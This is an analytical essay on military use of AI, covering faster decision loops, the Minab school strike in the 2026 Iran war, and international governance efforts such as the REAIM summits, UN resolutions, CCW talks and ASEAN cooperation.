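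The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 raised the same problem on a larger scale. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) writes that American forces used the Maven Smart System, a later form of Project Maven, and that the attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. One strike that day hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children.

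The known facts about Minab fit Raska's argument only partly. Just Security describes a preliminary military inquiry that attributed the strike to outdated target coding, and officials thought it unlikely that an AI system had introduced the error. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also blamed people. Reviewers could have noticed the school's new walls and separate entrance by comparing satellite images with older ones. O'Connor mentions other reports of over-reliance on AI, and by late November the Pentagon had not released its findings. On the present evidence, an old record that nobody checked properly would be enough to explain the strike, without an opaque algorithm or a deceptive enemy.

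A better check was also feasible. Spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, or one working day for 21 analysts. The attackers could have allowed time for this because they chose the day the war began.

People make mistakes without AI too. In 1988 the overwhelmed crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI can speed up errors if it copies existing procedures. He also said that armed forces cannot know whether their tools help unless they assess the results afterwards.

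### From January to April 2025

Raska's tone changed markedly within a few months. In his January commentary, *Will AI-Driven "Super-OODA Loops" Revolutionise Military Strategy and Operations?* (2025), he raises critics' doubts about AI's judgement near the start, then in effect asks what would follow if AI could make operations faster and more accurate than anyone had imagined. He treats orientation as one step among four and promises "unparalleled speed and precision". He discusses civilian deaths, hacking and accountability mainly in a closing section on ethics.

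In the April note, the dangers follow from how the loop works, and orientation is now the main thing at risk. The forecast hardly changed, and both pieces describe squadrons of uncrewed aircraft in nearly the same words. Raska may have become more worried, or he may have written differently for GC REAIM, the commission on military AI that published the note. Either way, the April note is the better guide to his argument because it explains how the benefits and dangers are connected.

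The note makes four recommendations:

- Military education should teach officers how AI systems work and fail, so that they can question the output and manage escalation under pressure.
- Armed forces should define who is responsible at every phase of the loop, and commanders must be able to examine and override what the system recommends.
- Rules should require protection against manipulation, including tests with hostile inputs, validation of data and safeguards against attacks on people's judgement.
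- International norms should cover the systems that gather intelligence and support command, as well as autonomous weapons, and should deal with transparency, escalation and verification.

Raska's fourth recommendation is the most important, since a rule about autonomous weapons alone would not cover Lavender. The others need more detail. Education won't help an officer who has 20 seconds to decide, and the right to override a recommendation is of little use without independent information. CSET comes closer to a working procedure by recommending that commanders set the time, place and context in which a unit may use a system, that operators in lethal operations pass examinations, and that units document errors. Lewis's main point was that armed forces should measure what their AI-assisted strikes actually did, but none of Raska's four recommendations covers this.

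### Objections to the faster loop

Johnson's fundamental objection to automating the loop is that AI cannot reliably complement people, let alone replace them, in understanding a strategic situation. Machine learning finds patterns in past data, but wars are rare and differ from one another, and the enemy reacts. There is so little data on nuclear war that a system would have to learn from simulations.

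Johnson's argument is partly out of date because he limited it to narrow, task-specific AI. Georgia Tech reports that American planners in the Iran war used Claude, a general-purpose language model, to help sort information and set priorities. Such a model can handle many more questions, but it still cannot learn from wars that never happened. CSET also argues that no system can remove all the uncertainty from a question such as what the enemy will do.

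Johnson also argues that restricting automation to tactical decisions won't contain its effects. For instance, a ship's automatic defences might sink a patrol boat in seconds and leave two governments with a crisis. Raska cites Johnson with approval and accepts that automation endangers orientation, but he doesn't answer the argument about tactical decisions. That argument bears directly on missile defence, the use of an AI-driven loop that is easiest to justify.

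Daniels doubts that the loop works beyond a fight between two pilots. An army has thousands of people who make decisions at different speeds and depend on one another, and acting at the right moment may matter more than acting first. Boyd partly anticipated this. Johnson quotes him as saying that the faster rhythm of lower levels must fit within the slower rhythm of higher ones.

The Iran war gives Daniels some support. The number of targets struck reached 13,000 within a month, and by July the American commander had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. Yet Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers in late November. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. Faster targeting clearly wasn't enough for victory, though slower targeting might have done no better. Raska acknowledges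 that strategists debate the OODA loop and mentions a newer four-step model designed for strategy, but he never shows that a faster loop brings an advantage above the tactical level.

In his June 2026 Commentary, Phua, then an incoming master's student at RSIS, describes a danger that can arise even when AI makes no mistake. Suppose AI correctly reports unusual Chinese naval activity near Taiwan. The ships might be there to send a political signal or to prepare for war, and working out which takes longer than detecting them. Leaders may move forces as a precaution before they know. China then sees those forces and reacts, so each government is partly responding to the effects of its own precautions.

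Phua therefore suggests that before leaders act on an AI-enabled warning, they ask whether the response is visible to others, whether it is reversible, whether it creates commitments that are hard to undo, and whether it narrows their own later options before they understand what is happening. Rechecking a sensor is much safer by this test than sending a fleet.

Phua's historical examples are the Soviet false alarm of 1983 and a Norwegian research rocket that alarmed Russia in 1995. In both cases people had time to reassess. He accepts that neither shows AI will cause similar crises, and that delay can also be dangerous. Raska also worries that speed leaves less room for reflection, but his argument relies mainly on systems being opaque or manipulated. Phua's argument adds to it by describing a problem that better testing and cleaner data would not solve.

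Raska's note also contains an unresolved conflict. He expects machines to carry out decisions in milliseconds while people only set the terms of the mission, yet he wants commanders to be able to question and override the system, which nobody can do in a few milliseconds. White would have commanders exercise control earlier. They would require near-certainty before automatic action in an ambiguous crisis, accept less against incoming missiles, and make restraint the default when the system's assessment is uncertain. This is a reasonable way to handle the missile, but in the case of the building, an officer still has time to look at the photographs.

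## What the programme says about international rules for military AI

Since 2023, the programme's researchers, mainly Harjani and Liu, have followed attempts to make international rules for military AI with a good deal of scepticism. Such rules are harder to make than an armed force's own rules, such as how long an officer must study a target before approving a strike, because rival governments have to accept them.

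### Where governments negotiate

The oldest talks concern only lethal autonomous weapon systems. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members set up an expert group on the subject in 2016. The treaty has 128 member states, which decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a result.

In 2023 the Netherlands held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague. According to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), the Dutch hoped to widen the discussion beyond autonomous weapons, include companies and researchers as well as governments, and give the diplomacy new momentum. The summits were open to every state except Russia, which the organisers excluded because of its invasion of Ukraine.

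Each summit produced a document for governments to endorse. Harjani and Liu (2026), in *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit*, compared the support for all three:

| Summit | Document | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | more than 50 | yes | yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | more than 60 | yes | no |
| A Coruña, 2026 | Pathways to Action | 40 by late February | no | no |

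At the first summit the Dutch foreign ministry also launched the Global Commission on REAIM (GC REAIM), which published its report, *Responsible by Design* (2025), two years later. Byung-se Yun chaired the 17 commissioners, who included Missy Cummings, the researcher whose doubts about military AI Raska had quoted. Raska sat on the expert advisory group, but the commissioners alone take responsibility for the conclusions, so the report is not a statement of his views.

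The title refers to the commission's main idea, that developers should build legal and ethical safeguards into a system from the start. For a targeting database like Lavender, this could mean first deciding what evidence an officer must see, then writing the software with a screen designed to show it.

The third forum is the UN General Assembly, where every member state has a vote and a majority is enough to pass a resolution. The Netherlands and South Korea took the subject there in 2024. In Resolution 79/239, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (2024), member states affirmed that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. He reported in June 2025. That December, in Resolution 80/58, member states arranged a three-day exchange in Geneva to discuss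 his report.

The United States voted for the 2024 resolution but joined Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia in voting against its successor. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the American delegation objected that the text could lead towards global governance of the technology.

### What a non-binding document can do

The three REAIM documents and the UN resolutions are not legally binding. If a government endorses "Pathways to Action" and then gives its army a targeting system that hasn't been properly tested, no court can punish it for ignoring the document, and no inspector will visit. But the laws of war still apply to its strikes, whatever it has or hasn't endorsed.

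A non-binding text can still have some influence. It gives governments a common vocabulary and gives critics, including defence ministry lawyers who want more testing, something to quote. It can also put a subject on the agenda. Resolution 80/58, for example, required the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs to send a written summary of the Geneva exchange to the General Assembly's committee on disarmament, so the subject would come before governments again after the meeting.

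Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta (2026) warn in *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism* that talk of responsibility may lead governments to treat their existing duties under human rights law as ethical aspirations. For example, an army that collects faces and phone records to fill a target list already has to respect the right to privacy, even if no summit document mentions it.

### The programme's view before A Coruña

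In March 2023, a month after the Hague summit, Wichuta Teeratanabodee, then one of the programme's authors, wrote about the summit's limitations and proposed ways forward. In June 2024 the programme turned to systems that the older talks had left out. Harjani asked in PacNet, a policy newsletter, whether Lavender meant it was time for an arms control agreement on AI. Eleven days later, Liu argued for moving beyond autonomous weapons.

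Lavender is a good reason to agree with Liu, because a treaty that required only a human decision would allow a 20-second approval.

Harjani's question is harder to answer because arms control agreements have usually limited things that inspectors can count, such as missiles and warheads. Nobody can reliably count copies of targeting software, and an update can change what it does overnight. An agreement could instead regulate conduct. For example, it might require armed forces to record what evidence an officer saw and for how long, and to show investigators those records after civilians die. But the records would contain secret intelligence, and Israel disputes even the basic description of what Lavender does.

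Harjani returned to the subject in January 2025, two months after the programme's arms control conference and a month before the consultation on autonomous weapons that RSIS listed. He summed up the previous year in military AI governance as "one step forward, two steps back". Six days later he wrote that the Seoul Blueprint needed "skin in the game", meaning something to lose. The criticism is fair, because endorsing or ignoring the document has no consequences.

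His verdict on 2024 now looks too harsh, though he could not have known how US policy would change. That year the United States endorsed the Blueprint and voted for the first UN resolution. In November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But by the end of 2025 the United States had voted against UN resolutions on both military AI and its nuclear uses.

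### What "Pathways to Action" left out

The third REAIM summit met in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. As it closed, Ermert (2026) reported in *Artificial Intelligence* that only 35 of 80 states had signed the summit's document. Three weeks later, Harjani and Liu put the figures at 40 of 85. They noted that the document was the first from REAIM that neither superpower supported.

Harjani and Liu offer several explanations. They think the summit lost some momentum because it was delayed from the second half of 2025. Relations between China and the United States had deteriorated. The United States and Europe had also fallen out over Greenland, adding to older disputes about Ukraine and the regulation of technology companies.

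Harjani and Liu then compare the document with GC REAIM's report. They find that it broadly follows the commission's three guiding principles: international law applies, design and testing should be systematic throughout a system's life, and the people involved need support to exercise informed human agency. It did much less with the five core recommendations. It included two of them:

- base the development and use of military AI on ethical principles and international law;
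- adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility throughout a system's life.

It omitted the other three:

- conclude a legally binding agreement to keep human control over decisions to authorise the use of nuclear weapons;
- establish a permanent mechanism for dialogue;
- develop a central network of experts to spread knowledge and help states build their capabilities.

Harjani and Liu are not surprised by the omissions. Nuclear-armed states don't want anyone to set conditions on their arsenals, and governments are wary of new international bodies because such bodies take money and staff to run. The two recommendations that remained are the easiest to accept, since many governments could say they already comply.

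The explanation about nuclear weapons is convincing. However, if the drafters dropped that recommendation to win over the superpowers, they did not succeed. The explanation about cost is weaker. On 17 June 2026, only four months after the summit, the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, opened a centre in Geneva for research, dialogue and capacity-building on AI and security. Just Security cautions that the centre cannot replace talks between governments, but it could do much of the work of an expert network. So money may not have been the main obstacle, and some governments may not have wanted REAIM to have permanent institutions.

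(Raska's role as an adviser means that Harjani and Liu were using a commission connected to their own programme as the standard for judging the summit. They don't mention this, but anyone can check their comparison against the two documents.)

### How much the endorsements reveal

Harjani and Liu call the number of endorsements a "barometer" of states' support for limits on military AI. This reading has some merit, because the same countries sponsored three similar documents in three years, and the fall from more than 60 endorsements to 40 is large.

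But governments can sign late, as five apparently did in the three weeks after the summit, so an early count may be too low. The count also gives every signature equal weight, although a country with no military AI gives up nothing by signing. And a signature doesn't show what an army does afterwards, which someone could only find out by comparing its testing and targeting procedures before and after signing.

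The American refusal probably has more to do with a change of government than with a delayed summit. The Trump administration also suspended work on the US's own declaration on responsible military AI, although Just Security notes that the administration hasn't rejected REAIM as firmly as it has rejected a UN role. To explain why some twenty other states are also absent, Harjani and Liu would need to identify which governments endorsed the 2024 document but not the 2026 one, and ask them why. They don't do this, so their account of lost momentum is plausible but untested.

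Harjani and Liu say the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored the UN resolutions themselves, to bring ideas from the REAIM summits to a larger group of states. They therefore call it misleading to blame the resolutions for drawing support away from REAIM, as some observers did. A Dutch statement to the General Assembly, *UNGA 1C80*, supports their account of the sponsors' intentions. In it, the Netherlands promised to continue the effort with South Korea and proposed opening the Geneva exchange to companies, academics and civil society.

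Whatever the sponsors intended, REAIM and the UN can compete for the same diplomats' time even when they complement each other in substance. A small foreign ministry might have one diplomat for all of disarmament, who could reasonably skip a summit document if the UN is about to discuss the same subject. Just Security warns of "process fatigue" for this reason. The number of forums was growing quickly. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, by Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, describes how talks on autonomous weapons also spread from Geneva to New York in 2025.

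### The vote on nuclear weapons

Seven weeks before the summit paper, Harjani examined the nuclear question with Maÿlis Mennesson, then an intern with the programme. Their paper, *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026), analyses Resolution 80/23, which the General Assembly passed in December 2025. The resolution covers nuclear command, control and communications, the systems that help leaders plan, warn them of an attack and transmit their orders.

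In the first paragraph, reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), the Assembly demanded "human control and oversight" of these systems until states eliminate nuclear weapons. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming the principle, and it put the subject on its agenda for 2026.

The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. Russia said the nuclear states should discuss the matter among themselves first. France, the United Kingdom and the United States objected that the text left out the possible benefits of AI, and China gave similar reasons. Pakistan wanted the resolution to cover more of the risks and to recognise that states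 manage their nuclear systems differently.

Mennesson and Harjani infer from this opposition that even a non-binding resolution can create expectations, which the nuclear powers wanted to avoid. The inference is reasonable but weaker for the United States, which might have opposed almost any text on military AI. It also voted against the general resolution on the subject and treats UN involvement in AI as a threat to its sovereignty.

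They also describe the result as a familiar divide between states with nuclear weapons and states without them. The vote does not fully fit that description, because nuclear-armed states cast only three of the 44 abstentions and six of the nine votes against. The other 44 states that declined to support the resolution have no nuclear weapons. Many of these were probably allies that rely on a nuclear power for protection, and winning them over may be more realistic than persuading Russia or the United States.

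The resolution also goes further than the agreement between Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. For example, a president might have sole authority to order a launch, but rely on software that filters the radar data and reports an incoming attack with 98 per cent confidence. The software would then determine nearly everything the president knew about the attack. Mennesson and Harjani accept that governments still have to define human control and oversight, and work out how to hold anyone accountable for systems they keep secret.

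### Geneva in June and November 2026

Harjani and Liu hoped that the Geneva exchange, held from 15 to 17 June 2026, would restore some of the lost momentum, but the results were mixed. The United States did not attend, and Joris and colleagues report that Israel and most of the large technology companies took no active part. Participants discussed measures ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge to keep it out of decisions to kill people. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that Russia firmly opposed anything binding and that participants agreed on little except the value of further talks.

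Delegates discussed decision-support systems, including the American Maven system, at a UN meeting open to every state. Liu had called for discussion of this wider subject two years earlier. Most states wanted a permanent UN process, and many favoured a working group that any member could join. China also supported a new process, although Just Security expects it to be cautious about rules that would limit its own forces.

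Joris and colleagues complain that delegates in the exchange hardly discussed the companies that supply the models, cloud computing and maintenance on which military AI depends. If Raska is right about how much of the technology comes from commercial firms, rules that address only governments will not cover many of the people who make the important design choices. REAIM has an advantage here because it was set up to include companies.

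The older talks on autonomous weapons reached their deadline in November. According to the Associated Press's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on rules. The CCW conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to make it binding. Campaigners blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language.

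This result differs from the votes in the General Assembly largely because of procedure. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* records overwhelming support for action in the Assembly, but a single objection can block action in a forum that requires consensus.

### What middle powers can do alone

Harjani and Liu argue that REAIM can survive without the superpowers because middle powers created it. They have been right so far. In February they didn't know whether anyone would host a fourth summit, but in June Kenya announced that it would hold one in Nairobi in April 2027.

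Keeping a forum going is much easier than making rules that matter. The most encouraging precedent is the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines, which Canada and other countries concluded without the United States, Russia or China. It helped make the weapon disreputable even among some states that never joined. But a landmine is easy to recognise, whereas an outsider can't tell by looking at a drone how its operators chose the target. In 2025 five of Russia's neighbours also decided to leave the treaty because they feared an attack.

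In any new UN process, states will have to choose between consensus and majority voting. Just Security suggests that a consensus rule might persuade the United States and Russia to take part, since either could then block a result it disliked. The November talks showed the drawback of that rule. With majority voting, the middle powers could finish a text, but the states that use military AI most would probably not follow it.

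A group of defence ministries could also refuse to buy targeting software unless it recorded what the operator saw before each approval. A supplier might then find it cheaper to include the feature for every customer. Singapore could not achieve much this way alone, but it would have more influence in a group that included the Netherlands and South Korea.

Harjani and Liu recommend that a fourth summit focus on putting safeguards into practice and stop producing outcome documents. The Nairobi summit could begin by asking the 40 states that endorsed "Pathways to Action" to report what they have changed since then. This would also create some of the "skin in the game" that Harjani wanted, because a government with nothing to report would have to admit it in front of the others.

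### Southeast Asia

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has taken a more modest approach. In February 2025 its defence ministers adopted a joint statement on cooperation on AI in defence. They called for building "collective AI knowledge and capacity" through existing bodies such as the ASEAN Cyber Defence Network. They also encouraged the expert groups they run with outside partners to include AI in their work. These commitments are mainly about learning together and don't limit what any member's forces may do.

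In *AI in Defence*, Muhammad Faizal Bin Abdul Rahman (2025) proposes ways to build on the statement. He works in RSIS's Regional Security Architecture Programme, so his paper is not the Military Transformations Programme's work. He draws on the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, when both sides used many drones, and AI-generated videos spread false stories about the conflict. He worries that drones make small strikes cheap enough to become routine, and that one such strike could start a larger war.

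Some of his proposals are administrative. Defence officials would share their analysis of AI risks more widely within their ministries and meet the ASEAN group on civilian AI, which currently belongs to a separate part of the organisation. Military cyber units would exchange information with civilian emergency teams about attacks on AI systems.

He also suggests testing the technology in joint exercises. In a maritime exercise, for example, navies could use AI to predict what a ship's crew intends from the ship's movements, and sea drones to patrol a larger area. They could then learn where the software makes mistakes before they rely on it in a dispute.

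He hopes that governments could use such exercises to develop confidence-building measures, including advance notice of drone deployments near maritime borders and a regional consensus on the minimum level of human oversight. Advance notice is the more promising of the two because a neighbour could check it against its own radar, but could not check how closely anyone was supervising the drone. Notice that a drone was on a routine patrol could also prevent the kind of reaction that Phua fears.
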